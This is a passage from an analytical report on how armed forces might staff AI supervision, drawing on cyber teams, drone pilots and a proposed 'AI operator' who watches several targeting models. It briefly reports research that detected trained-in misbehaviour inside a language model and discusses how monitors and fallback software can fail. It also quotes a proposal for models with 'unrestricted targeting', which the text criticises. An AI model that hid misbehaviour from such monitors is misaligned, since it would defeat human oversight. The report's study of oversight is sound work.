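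The visitors also need the local staff's trust, as C4ISRNet's *The US Air Force is using a new cyber training platform* (2020) points out. Exercises can help build that trust. In August 2023, protection teams from the Navy and Air Force searched military networks in Hawaii for weaknesses while an Army team played the attacker, according to U.S. Fleet Cyber Command's *Joint Cyber Operations Strengthen DoD Networks* (2023).

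### Did specialisation work?

All 133 U.S. military cyber teams reached what the Pentagon calls full operational capability in May 2018, after about five years of building (Bertuca, 2018, *U.S. military cyber teams fully operational*). The Air Force's 39 teams finished more than four months ahead of the deadline. Five years is quite fast for a force that needed new courses, new units and thousands of people with security clearances.

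The Cyber Mission Force could reach "full operational capability" without filling every planned post. The criteria included a "high percentage" of trained and certified personnel, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves full operational capability* (2018). The figures in GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) add up to 5,113 people on the teams at the end of 2024, about 82 per cent of the almost 6,200 originally planned. The two counts may not cover exactly the same posts, but the force doesn't seem to have grown much since 2018. Cyber Command had said in 2022 that it would add at least 14 teams.

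Staffing varied a lot between specialties. The table uses figures for the 2021 fiscal year from GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022).

| Specialty | Share of authorised posts filled |
|---|---|
| Army cyber operations specialist (enlisted) | 98% |
| Army cyber network defender (enlisted) | 96% |
| Air Force cyber warfare operations (enlisted) | 93% |
| Army cyber warfare technician (warrant officer) | 68% |
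| Marine Corps cyber defensive operator (enlisted) | 56% |
| Army information protection technician (warrant officer) | 54% |

The Army's worst shortages were among warrant officers, who are supposed to be its deepest technical experts. Some of the shortage was temporary, because the pandemic had disrupted their training. But the defender specialties were also hard to fill because they take soldiers from other jobs, require a Top Secret clearance and add three years to a soldier's service.

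A specialty can be almost fully staffed overall and still be badly short of people in some roles. Army cyber operations specialists fill eight roles at Cyber Command, and officials told GAO that three were critically short of people. Suppose that the specialty has 1,000 posts and 980 people. If all 20 vacancies are in three roles with 60 posts between them, those roles are missing a third of their staff while the specialty as a whole is 98 per cent full. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps didn't record staffing by role in their main personnel systems. An armed force that created an "AI operator" specialty could make the same mistake if it counted operators without recording which models they could work with.

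Keeping people was expensive too. The best figures are for operators who break into foreign networks, not for defenders. Their training takes one to nearly three years, and officials estimated that it costs $220,000 to $500,000 per person. The Navy and Air Force required three more years of service in return. The Marine Corps required none, so its operators could leave about 13 months after qualifying. If training costs $400,000, that comes to about $133,000 per year of work for an operator who stays three years, and about $369,000 per year for one who leaves after 13 months.

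The services spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses between 2017 and 2021, and still had trouble keeping people. In 2017 the Army paid 100 cyber operations specialists $2.9 million, or $29,000 each. In 2021 it paid 72 of them $3.5 million, or almost $49,000 each. Bonuses can still save money, because replacing one of these soldiers who had the most advanced training cost about $400,000, while the retention bonus was $92,000 over six years.

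None of these figures measures whether the networks became safer. An improvement would be hard to show even with secret data, because better defenders may find more intruders, which makes a network look less safe. The public evidence shows that armed forces can build a technical profession in a few years, but there is much weaker evidence on how much the profession improved defence.

### The dispute over who supplies the force

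Making cyber a specialty left open who should manage the specialists. Cyber Command needed them, but the individual services recruited them, gave them much of their training and decided where they went next. Federal News Network's *Here is what a separate cyber force could look like* (2025) reports that people arrived at the command with uneven knowledge and experience. GAO found that every service ran its own course for cyber defence analysts, even though the Pentagon had put the Army in charge of a joint one.

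A summary published by the Senate Armed Services Committee describes operators who spent three years in an important cyber job and then had to move to an unrelated one. Their skills faded, and many left for better-paid work outside the military. A similar problem had helped persuade the Army to create its Cyber Branch more than a decade earlier. A specialty gives people a formal career path, but it doesn't keep them in the right job if whoever controls postings has other priorities.

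In November 2025 the Pentagon said the services' traditional methods had "not met the unique requirements" of fighting in cyberspace. Its remedy, CYBERCOM 2.0, lets Cyber Command screen candidates and set standard incentive pay. It also lets operators serve several tours in cyber jobs and later teach. The services keep their central role in supplying people.

Some members of Congress want a separate Cyber Force instead. Lawfare's *Implementing Cybercom 2.0 Should Not Postpone Establishing a Cyber Force* (2026) quotes Representative Pat Fallon's complaint that only one of the 13 or so generals and admirals at Cyber Command had a cyber background. That matters for promotion as well as expertise, because ambitious officers notice which backgrounds lead to senior posts.

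A report by two Washington think tanks estimated that a separate Cyber Force would cost $10 billion and take a year or more to create (Stassis, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*). A former senior official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Space Force and US Space Command "want to do each other's jobs", and expected the same trouble in cyber (*Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls*). In June 2026, an amendment to create a Cyber Force under the Army narrowly failed in a Senate committee (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*).

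Other countries have gone further. Singapore created a Digital and Intelligence Service in 2022, alongside its army, navy and air force, and Germany decided in 2024 to make its cyber organisation a full service. The American dispute suggests that creating a job code for AI specialists would be easier than keeping them in the units that need them.

### Drone pilots

The US Air Force had similar trouble with drone pilots. It first borrowed pilots from other aircraft, then created a separate career for drone pilots around 2010. Demand for drone flights grew faster than the Air Force could train pilots. In early 2015 its leaders said they needed 300 new drone pilots a year but were training only 180 and losing 240. Drone pilots flew 900 to 1,100 hours a year, while pilots in a cockpit typically flew 200 to 300.

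Drone pilots also had less status and won fewer promotions. The Air Force said they won fewer promotions because commanders had tended to send weaker pilots to drones in the early years. A commander asked to release somebody for AI duty might well choose a weaker performer too. In 2013 the Pentagon announced a medal that drone pilots could win and ranked it above the Bronze Star, but cancelled it two months later because veterans objected so strongly. In 2015 the Air Force raised a monthly payment for some drone pilots from $650 to $1,500, though higher pay does little to shorten long shifts unless enough people stay to share them.

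### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

Cyber defence became a separate job partly because keeping a network running can conflict with searching it for problems. The same conflict could arise with AI. Someone responsible for delivering 300 targets an hour has a reason not to pause the software and investigate a doubtful label. A specialist who answers to a different boss might be more willing to do so. Advanced cyber training also shows that teaching people a difficult skill and then moving them to another job is wasteful.

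But cyber defenders usually have an opponent. When they find an intruder's program, they know something is wrong, and knowledge of how intruders behave is useful on many networks. Many AI errors involve no enemy. At Minab, the reported problem was an old database entry. In the Air Force's experiments, software proposed using an infrared-guided weapon in cloud. An enemy can also deceive AI, and cyber specialists may be well suited to finding that kind of fault. But a machine learning expert who knows nothing about infrared weapons could miss the error in the cloudy-weather plan.

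Cyber defenders also had their own domain. The Pentagon declared cyberspace a domain of conflict in 2004, alongside land, sea, air and space. AI is instead spread across the tools of other specialists, and a medic, a logistics officer and an air battle manager may all use it for work that has little in common. The US services, which have been creating specialties in AI and robotics in 2025 and 2026, have to decide whether those specialties will cover all of this work or only part of it.

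This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because everyone's tools already contained computers when the Army decided that network defence needed specialists. The specialty was workable because some knowledge, such as how traffic moves and how attackers hide, applied to most networks. Some knowledge of AI also carries over from one tool to another, including how to test a model, choose a threshold and notice that the data no longer resemble the model's training data. It isn't clear how much that knowledge helps an operator who doesn't know the job the tool is for.

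Cyber specialists never took over all the work. GAO counted 60,763 military and civilian personnel in organisations that conduct cyber operations, and about 8 per cent of them (5,113) are in the Cyber Mission Force. In the Air Force, 90 per cent of the personnel it keeps under its own control are in communications squadrons that mostly run and secure networks. GAO's count also leaves out about 3,000 posts on Navy ships. The cyber precedent therefore supports adding a small number of experts to a much larger group of ordinary users and maintainers, who keep most of the responsibility.

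Protection teams are probably the most useful part of the cyber precedent. A visiting AI team could spend a week testing a planning tool, including on cloudy days, and reading a sample of the options it rejects. The battle managers who own the tool would supply the knowledge of weapons and weather, just as the air base's staff explain to a cyber protection team what normal network traffic looks like. But a team that visits for a week can't help when a wrong label appears on the screen for 40 seconds during a battle. An armed force would need somebody in the room who understands both the software and the combat.

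## What would a dedicated AI operator do?

The fullest proposal for such a specialist divides the knowledge between a person who fights and a person who looks after the AI, often from somewhere else. Eric Velte and Aaron Dant suggested this "AI operator" in a June 2023 opinion article for C4ISRNET. They called for "a higher level of human interaction with AI models than simply stop/go", and thought Pentagon leaders were wrong to believe they had to choose between AI that waits for people and AI that nobody supervises. Their operator would help train and test the models, look after them in battle, and act as a link to the troops who depend on them.

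In 2024 Feldman and colleagues turned the idea into a full design in *War Elephants*. Velte, Dant and Philip Feldman worked for ASRC Federal, a government contractor, and Harry Dreany worked for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab. ASRC Federal promotes the proposal on its website alongside its AI work for NASA and other agencies. Contractors could profit from the design because it calls for several models where an armed force might otherwise buy one, plus new tools for watching them. The authors' interest in the proposal doesn't make it wrong, but the paper relies on analogy and reports no experiment, so readers have no trial results to weigh against that interest.

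### One person fights and another watches the models

Feldman and colleagues start from an arrangement they consider brittle, in which one person supervises three weapons that all run the same model. An enemy who learns to fool that model can fool all three weapons. The person often can't change how the model behaves, so the only choice is to stop using it and fight in some other, possibly riskier way.

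In their design, the warfighter still directs the weapons, while a group of operators watches several models that run at once, each with different training data or a different internal structure. The operators compare the outputs, look for signs that the active model is performing poorly, and switch to another if it is. If no model suits the situation, they turn the AI off or fall back on conventional software that follows fixed rules. They also advise on the development of new models, because they know how the current ones fail.

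Jamming can cut the operators off from the weapons, so the design adds "proxy operators", which are AI programs close to the fighting. A proxy learns by watching the human operators work, and warns them if a weapon seems to be departing from the rules of engagement. When the link fails, the proxy takes over. A rule-based failsafe backs up the proxy and can withdraw a weapon that behaves oddly, gets conflicting information or goes too long without human supervision.

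### What the elephants contribute

Feldman and colleagues base their separation of the operator from the warfighter on the war elephant. They credit King Pyrrhus of Epirus with dividing the work, so that the mahout (the elephant's handler) steered while soldiers fought from a tower on the elephant's back.

In another story, enemy agents drugged the drinking water of Mahmud of Ghazni's elephants in 1023, and the elephants rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered his men to kill them, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. An expert handler may therefore have better options than destroying the animal. Sabotaging AI could also have political effects. Gallego warned Hegseth that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an incident with an autonomous weapon. That gives an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a system that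 the Pentagon fielded in a hurry.

The stories are good illustrations but weak evidence. A mahout might know one animal for years, whereas an update can replace a model overnight. A panicking elephant is also obvious to everyone nearby, but when a model mislabels a decoy, the label looks the same as a correct one, so the operator first has to work out that something has gone wrong.

Even with expert handlers, war elephants needed the equivalent of a stop button. The Roman historian Livy wrote that Carthaginian drivers at the battle of the Metaurus in 207 BC carried a chisel and mallet to kill elephants that ran out of control, and that the drivers killed more elephants than the enemy did.

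Feldman and colleagues draw an alarming lesson from mahouts, who often got their elephants drunk before combat, which made them more aggressive but harder to control. They take this as a reason to give each weapon several models, such as one that avoids the enemy and one that engages. They add that a model with "unrestricted targeting" might be desirable in "very special conditions". They want people to control changes of model directly, probably with automatic time limits. But they also want operators to keep weapons within international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and it is hard to see how unrestricted targeting could comply.

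### Complementing people or substituting for them

Feldman and colleagues describe their design as "complementation", in which people and machines contribute different strengths and do better together than either would alone. They contrast it with "substitution", in which the more capable one does the job alone. They also count it as substitution when a person on the loop waits to take over if the AI misbehaves.

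Their main modern example is chess. Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which people play with the help of computers, and in 2005 two amateurs using three computers won an open tournament against teams that included grandmasters. This is fairly good evidence that comparing several programs can be a skill. But chess programs have since become so strong that a person adds little to them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across many tasks, people with AI usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. So a person and an AI don't necessarily complement each other just because a system's designers intended them to.

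The operator's job also looks a lot like what the paper criticises, because the operator will spend most of a shift waiting for a model to go wrong. The difference is that when one does, the operator can choose another model as well as stop the current one.

### A decoy on the coastal road

Suppose the enemy parks an inflatable launcher on the coastal road, with a heater where the engine would be, hoping the ship will waste one of its six missiles. The crew's active model uses infrared video, and a second model uses radar images. The decoy is warm in the right place but contains almost no metal, so it fools the infrared model but not the radar model. The times in the table are invented.

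| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The infrared model labels the object a launcher, with 96 per cent confidence |
| 1 | Software compares this with the radar model's 30 per cent and alerts the operator |
| 3 | The operator notices the alert |
| 15 | The operator has compared the images and suspects a decoy |
| 20 | The operator has told the battle manager |
| 26 | The battle manager has understood and put the attack on hold |

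The software detects the problem first and signals it as a disagreement between two labels, which is easy to understand. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* calls for warnings like this, which a person can recognise in time to respond "before consequence".

In this case the warning is late. A battle manager who takes eight seconds to accept a recommendation on the stop/go screen will have sent the order 18 seconds before the hold. The ship's missile needs four minutes to arrive, so the crew could still divert it if it accepts new orders in flight. With a fast enough weapon, the warning would come after the strike.

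The software could instead hold back a recommendation whenever the models disagree. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals for Congress, recommends giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may stop one person from approving without thinking, but it is far too short for two people to confer.

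### Should the operator switch, and who decides?

The operator now has to choose between the models. Suppose that the infrared model is normally right about 95 per cent of objects and the radar model about 90 per cent, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that each object is either a launcher or not. The models will disagree about 14 per cent of objects, or 42 out of 300 an hour. The infrared model will be right in 68 per cent of those cases, so an operator who always sided with the radar model would be wrong about two times in three.

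So the operator needs other evidence, such as the images themselves, and should usually correct the label on one object rather than switch models. Switching makes sense if the enemy uses many decoys. If every decoy fools the infrared model and none affects the radar model, the radar model becomes the more accurate of the two overall once decoys make up more than about 5 per cent of the objects. In a battle, though, nobody knows that percentage. Feldman and colleagues want operators to "always keep the most effective model active", but an operator can't easily tell which model that is without knowing which labels were right.

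Another difficulty is whether operators should have the authority, as the paper proposes, to override, disable or swap models themselves. For weapons, turning off a faulty model should be uncontroversial, because the last public version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires a way for operators to switch functions off.

Replacing it with another is more complicated. The directive calls for additional testing of each new "operating state", and changes to how a weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again. Three models and a rule-based fallback give four states and 12 possible switches between them, while six models and a fallback give seven states and 42 switches. Senior officials also have to review an autonomous weapon again if its new algorithms differ enough to fall outside its earlier approval, unless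 the weapon is exempt, as some defensive systems are. An operator could choose among models that officials had already tested and approved, but couldn't load a new one during a battle.

These rules don't cover the coastal crew's software because it isn't a weapon, so the commander would have to say who may switch models. A sensible rule might let the operator put any label on hold but require the battle manager's consent to change the active model, since that affects every later target.

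Feldman and colleagues go further and make the operator accountable for the "effectiveness and proportionality" of the models. That seems a mistake, because proportionality in the law of war means weighing a particular attack's expected harm to civilians against its expected military advantage, and an operator watching models from a distance may know little about either.

### Can anyone see a model going wrong from the inside?

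The paper proposes that operators monitor models "at a neural network level", which means watching the internal activity as well as the labels. Of its three example displays, two show activity inside language models and the third comes from research on which parts of a scene attract people's attention. None shows anyone detecting a failure in a weapon. The paper says a good model's behaviour will look complex, neither too simple nor chaotic, but gives no measure of this that an operator could use.

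A model can have millions or billions of internal values, and no one can read them as they change, but software can summarise them. Engineers could record a model's activity in response to thousands of real launchers, then set software to raise an alarm when a new object produces activity far outside the usual range. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used a simple, related program to read a language model's internal activity, and could predict almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave. But they had trained the misbehaviour into the model themselves, so it may have been unusually easy to find.

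Decoys are a particularly hard case for this method. A good decoy fools a model because it resembles the launchers in the training data, so the model's internal activity may look normal too. The method should work better on unusual inputs, such as images from a damaged camera or images of a type of vehicle that wasn't in the training data. But if such inputs are rare, most alarms will probably still be false, as with a radar alarm for rare threats.

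### Different models can make the same mistake

Running several models helps most if they fail independently. If 10 per cent of decoys fool each of three models, and the failures are unrelated, only one decoy in 1,000 will fool all three. But if half of the decoys that fool one model also fool the other two, one in 20 will fool all three, which is 50 times as many.

Experience with ordinary software is discouraging. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions were individually quite reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than unrelated faults would explain, since programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult.

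Neural networks have a similar weakness. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including some with a different structure or separate training data. This is a serious problem for the proposal, which relies on those two kinds of difference. But the images were digital, while an inflatable launcher has to work from several angles and in changing light.

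In their C4ISRNET article, Velte and Dant recognise part of the problem. They criticise the habit of customising existing "foundation" models, because every customised version can inherit the original's gaps and biases. They want different teams to build models from different data. That would be expensive, and government policy may be moving the other way. Gallego's letter quotes the White House's aim to "adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies", which could mean that many military models derive from the same one.

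Using models with different sensors probably offers more protection than using models with different training. To fool both models in the coastal case, the enemy would have to add metal to the decoy as well as heat. The enemy could well do this, but each decoy would be heavier and more expensive. At Minab, using several models would not have helped if they had all relied on the same outdated record.

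### The specialist can stop checking too

An operator whose models are nearly always right also faces the automation conundrum, even though the op-ed presents the operator as an answer to it. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber employed the person behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over when necessary, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that this person had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip.

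The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. An AI operator could recognise this kind of signal without seeing inside the model. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put two people in each test car, one ready to drive and one following the software, close to the division of labour Feldman and colleagues propose. A second person might well have kept the driver off the phone, but would have been less likely to notice the changing labels, understand them and warn the driver within 5.6 seconds.

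Giving the operator more to do might help. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners looking and measures how many they catch. An armed force could similarly add simulated decoys to the operator's display, provided they never reached the part of the system that fires. If the operator caught only 60 per cent of them, the commander would know how much protection the operator was providing.

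### When software supervises software

Proxy operators address a real problem. CSIS points out that nearly every drone, ground robot and uncrewed boat depends on a continuous link to a person, and most become useless if jamming or distance cuts it.

But someone must still check the proxy. It learns by imitation, so it can pick up bad habits as well as good ones. If human operators rarely question the active model, the proxy won't learn to. The important decisions are also rare. Suppose people switch models 20 times in 100,000 labels. A useless proxy that never switched would still match them 99.98 per cent of the time. A test would have to measure performance on those 20 occasions, ideally with the jamming and deception that would accompany a lost link.

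The proxy does not legally count as a human in the loop, although Feldman and colleagues say it preserves the "human in the loop" ethos. The directive defines an operator as "a person", so a weapon that goes on choosing and attacking targets under a proxy is an autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that confusing the categories of autonomy can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces deploy weapons. Calling the proxy an operator could cause that confusion. "Second automatic check" is a more accurate name, and such a check could still be valuable if it catches errors that the first model misses.

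The failsafe is the most convincing part of this arrangement, because conventional software can reliably enforce a time limit or a map boundary. It can't do the same for a rule against attacking civilians, because it would need another program to identify civilians. Patriot's software was also conventional, and it misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile.

If the drones always return home after losing contact for ten minutes, an enemy can also get rid of them by jamming their communications for ten minutes.

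### Does the extra person save time?

The operator in the decoy scenario took 26 seconds to get the attack put on hold. If the same alert had appeared on the battle manager's own screen, the manager might have noticed it at three seconds and taken 20 more to compare the images, because the manager is less practised than the operator. The hold would then have come at 23 seconds, three seconds sooner.

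The operator does save the manager's attention. At 42 disagreements an hour, a manager who spent 20 seconds on each would lose 14 minutes. If the operator dismissed two-thirds of them and passed on the other 14, the manager would spend about two and a half minutes in total, at 11 seconds each to listen and act. The arrangement therefore helps a busy crew with slow weapons, but may harm a crew that has only seconds to act.

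This work would occupy the operator for less than ten minutes an hour per crew. An operator with only one crew would be idle most of the time and might not be paying attention when a decoy appeared. The operator could cover four crews and stay below 70 per cent utilisation, but all four would need help at once if the enemy put out decoys everywhere at the same time.

An operator could do much of their most useful work before the battle. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that policy on autonomous weapons should define human judgment for the whole engagement, and must not focus too narrowly on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on. An operator with a week to prepare could inflate a decoy launcher, film it with every sensor, and find out which models misclassify it as real. The directive already requires similar work. Before officials approve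 fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, they must verify that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

The closest military trial so far may be the MASH experiment in May 2026, where developers sat behind the crews and changed the software as problems appeared. The official account includes no comparison with crews who lacked that help. A proper test would give one group of crews an alert on their own screens, a second group the same alert and an AI operator, and a third group the alert and an extra battle manager. The third group is important because any extra person might help. The organisers could plant decoys and record how many each group attacked, how many real launchers it failed to attack, and how long it took to decide.

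## Should AI expertise sit with specialists or with every user?

No armed force appears to have run such a test, but the US Army has already begun creating jobs for experts in AI, software and robots. The Pentagon is also encouraging ordinary officers and airmen to use AI, and sometimes to build it. The disagreement is over whether understanding the software should be left to a few experts or expected of everyone who relies on it.

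### Four new Army jobs

The AI and machine learning officer, or 49B, is the job most directly concerned with AI. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reports that the Army created the job on 31 October 2025 and would take applications in January and early February 2026. Selected officers were due to move into it by 1 October. It was unclear how many the Army wanted. The officers get graduate-level training and learn to build, deploy and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025).

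*Army Creating New Artificial Intelligence-Focused Occupational Specialty and Officer Field*, a Military.com article from July 2025, describes internal documents that proposed an AI job for officers, a specialty for enlisted soldiers and a track for warrant officers. In December the Army launched only the officers' job and said it was "exploring" adding warrant officers. It doesn't appear to have announced either of the other two since. That is a pity, because the Army expects warrant officers to remain technical experts while other officers move on to command.

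The Army has warrant officers who write software. Morris (2026), in *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*, describes a group of at least seven who qualified in June 2026 as software operations technicians, or 280As, after 12 months of training and work on a software team. One of them, DJ Barroga, visits units to find out whether they need new software or have a problem with how they work. Barroga said soldiers sometimes have "a totally different issue" from the one their leaders describe.

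The robotics technician, or 390A, is also a warrant officer. The first ten graduated on 2 October 2026 after a 19-week course in coding, AI and robotics, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*. Their main job is to advise the commanders of brigades and special forces groups on using robots, but they can also program, build and repair the robots. Slayton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* that students ended the course by designing, printing and coding a robotic system in field conditions.

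Drone specialists, or 15Xs, are enlisted soldiers who assemble, fix and fly drones. The Army had trained 250 by the end of August 2026 and expected to have 770 by the end of the year, according to Nieberg (2026) in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*. That target looks realistic, since about 30 were graduating each week, which would bring the total to about 760 after 17 more weeks.

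| Job | Rank | Training | Known numbers | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning officer (49B) | Officer | Graduate level | Not public | Build, deploy and maintain AI |
| Software operations technician (280A) | Warrant officer | 12 months | At least 7 in June 2026 | Build software |
| Robotics technician (390A) | Warrant officer | 19 weeks | 10 in October 2026 | Advise commanders, build and repair robots |
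| Drone specialist (15X) | Enlisted | 15 weeks | 250 by August 2026 | Operate and repair drones |

The proposed AI operator would watch several models during a battle and switch between them, but none of the published job descriptions includes that work. A 49B officer probably has the right knowledge, and a commander could assign one to do it. The 390A has the right relationship with a commander, but the job is about robots, and software that ranks targets in a headquarters may not involve any.

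The word "operator" can also mislead here, because Army special operations forces would call the proposed AI operator an "integrator". Wasickanin (2026) explains in *Forging Overmatch* that these forces train "operators" to fly and maintain drones, and train "integrators" on a separate 18-week course to take the systems apart and modify them.

### Other countries

Other countries have also reorganised around drones, data and AI. Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch in 2024. In the same year, France set up AMIAD, a defence ministry agency for AI, and China created an Information Support Force to run military networks and data. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed a "Digital Warfighter" group, which would put technical specialists alongside front-line troops.

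The British idea is the closest of these to an AI operator, because its specialists would work beside the people fighting. The others are organisations, and we can't tell from them who watches a model during a battle. Soldiers in any of these countries may already be doing that under another job title.

### The case for specialists

A specialist can learn how a particular model fails, whereas a user may see the same failure too rarely to recognise it. Suppose a planning tool makes one kind of mistake in every 500 recommendations, and a crew reads 60 a week. The crew will see the mistake about once every two months, and will probably blame it on bad luck. A specialist who collects reports from 20 such crews will see it two or three times a week.

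The specialist needs somewhere to send those reports. That may be the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which a memo of 1 October 2026 ordered the Army to set up (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). But because the command is for buying and developing autonomous systems, it could easily leave out decision support, where much of the supervising happens.

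Another reason to use specialists is that other duties compete for a user's attention. Army special operations leaders decided that a member of a 12-person special forces team could not also be its robotics expert. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown said the role "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat", as Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*. The 1993 complacency experiment supports this, although a specialist with little to monitor may lose focus too.

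Major Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer, makes a similar argument about AI in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He worked with AI and drones as a battalion operations officer during the 82nd Airborne Division's deployment to the Middle East. At one launch site, a single computer could take in up to 20 sensor feeds. At a hypothetical rate of one detection per feed per minute, that would be 1,200 detections an hour, far more than one person could check. Software has to filter them, and a person has to notice when the filter is wrong.

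Ziller wants "tactical autonomous systems specialists" to check the most important detections, pick out false positives and recognise when an algorithm's performance has declined. This job is closer to the AI operator than any existing Army job, although the specialists would also carry batteries, repair networks and fight alongside the infantry. That seems a lot for one career field, so Ziller wants small teams in which people have different roles.

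### The case for training everyone

Even a very good specialist can't make the decision for the commander. Ziller also argues that commanders must know enough to decide when to trust, question or override a recommendation. If they don't, they will defer to the specialist instead of the software. The West Point experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because it made little difference to the cadets whether advice came from an AI or a person.

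Specialists are also scarce. Keeping one on duty around the clock takes about five people, so covering ten division headquarters would take 50. The Army has orders to put AI-driven command and control in its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027, according to Federal News Network's *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers* (2025). The Marine Corps chose only seven people for AI fellowships in one round and three in the next, as its notices *2026.1 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* and *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Selection Results* (2026) show.

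The Army has struggled to keep the experts it trains. Captain Nathaniel Fairbank, a graduate of its AI Scholars programme, describes the problem in another article for the Modern War Institute. The programme sends about 20 officers a year to a leading university for two years, then to the Army's AI centre for two more. Of the first seven considered for on-time promotion to major, only four were promoted, compared with more than 80 per cent of captains generally. The Army had spent over $350,000 on each.

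Seven is a small group. If each officer had an 80 per cent chance of promotion, four or fewer would still be promoted about 15 per cent of the time. But Fairbank's explanation doesn't depend on the statistics. Officers have about four and a half years as captains before the promotion board meets. The programme takes four years, a required course takes six months, and a job leading soldiers takes at least a year, which adds up to at least five and a half years. Officers also compete with one another for top ratings, which their superiors can give to no more than half of them.

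Recruiting replacements is hard too. In Fairbank's year the Army nominated 20 candidates, and Carnegie Mellon University rejected 12 as academically too weak. A dedicated career field such as the 49B may fix the promotion problem, since AI work would count as the officer's proper job. Fairbank welcomes it but warns against putting all the AI talent there. At the AI centre, infantry officers and logisticians built the best tools for their own fields.

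Finally, people with no specialist nearby are already using AI. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives military staff access to commercial AI tools. DefenseScoop found that it got mixed reviews and left people with many questions about how to use it in their work. The Air Force has since announced AI training for all its airmen (Aviation A2Z, 2026, *US Air Force launches AI training program for all airmen*). The think tank RAND argued in August 2026 that the Air Force should treat AI skills as part of readiness in all its critical career fields (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*). It suggested short certificates that people could add to over time.

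### What can a short course teach?

One example is the new 48-hour elective at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Hauck (2026), in *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*, reports that 130 officers took it, including chaplains and medical officers. Nearly two-thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. The officers learned how language models work, and each built an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks) to use in their next unit. The college expects the number of graduates from the elective to nearly triple next year.

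The instructors compare AI to a rifle, which soldiers learn to take apart before they fire it. The comparison is partly right, because someone who knows how a language model produces text is less likely to treat its answer as a database entry. But a model, unlike a rifle, may behave differently after an update, and general lessons about language models won't teach users that a particular planning tool ignores cloud cover.

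A little training could make things worse if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people who know a little about AI trust it too much. The college could check this by giving its students the aircraft test before and after the elective.

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), James Ryseff of RAND argues that people learn to supervise AI mostly by working with it. Ryseff says explanations tend to make people defer to AI without making them more accurate, while repeated practice gives them a sense of a system's strengths and weaknesses, much as working with a colleague does. Ryseff therefore wants armed forces to put prototypes into exercises early.

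Practice teaches users less about how software fails when the software is rarely wrong. A crew that works through 100 recommendations from software that is right 99.8 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. That crew would think very highly of the software and have no idea how it fails. Trainers would have to plant mistakes, and they would need someone who has studied the model's failures to make them realistic. Specialists may therefore do as much good by supplying examples for everyone else's training as by watching screens.

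### Experts inside the unit

The Army already places some specialists with the people they help. Ziller's examples include forward observers, who direct artillery fire, and mortar teams, which have their own skills but live and fight with the infantry. An AI specialist in the same position would learn what the commander cares about and which mistakes matter most. The 390A graduates will work roughly this way at brigade level. One of them told Lawrence that an adviser must understand the tactical situation to do the job.

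However, an embedded specialist is less independent than a visiting one, especially if the commander writes the specialist's evaluation. An armed force could combine embedded specialists with visiting teams like those in cyber defence, and have the embedded specialists report faults to a technical office outside the unit as well as to the commander.

Another option is to keep experts in their original branch. The Army's logistics branch rewrote its career rules so that data jobs count as the experience officers need for promotion. Fairbank says this attracted two AI Scholars from other branches, an engineer and an infantryman. The change takes few resources and produces people who know both the work and the software, but it does little for units that need an expert right away.

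Commanders could also take a short course designed for their job. The Army has tried a three-week course for officers and senior sergeants who will lead units with robots (U.S. Army, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*). It also commissions technology executives as part-time reserve officers, but they are unlikely to help a crew with a doubtful label because they advise the Army's senior leaders on strategy (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*).

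The choice also depends on how broad the AI's task is. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force acquisition officer, wanted to start with narrow uses so that operators could second-guess the results. With such uses, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, people can still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the answer should look like. A tool that only matches tankers to aircraft needs little more than an experienced tanker planner to check it. A tool that draws up the whole attack is much harder for any one user to judge, so the case for a specialist is stronger.

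### Writing the commander's intent into the software

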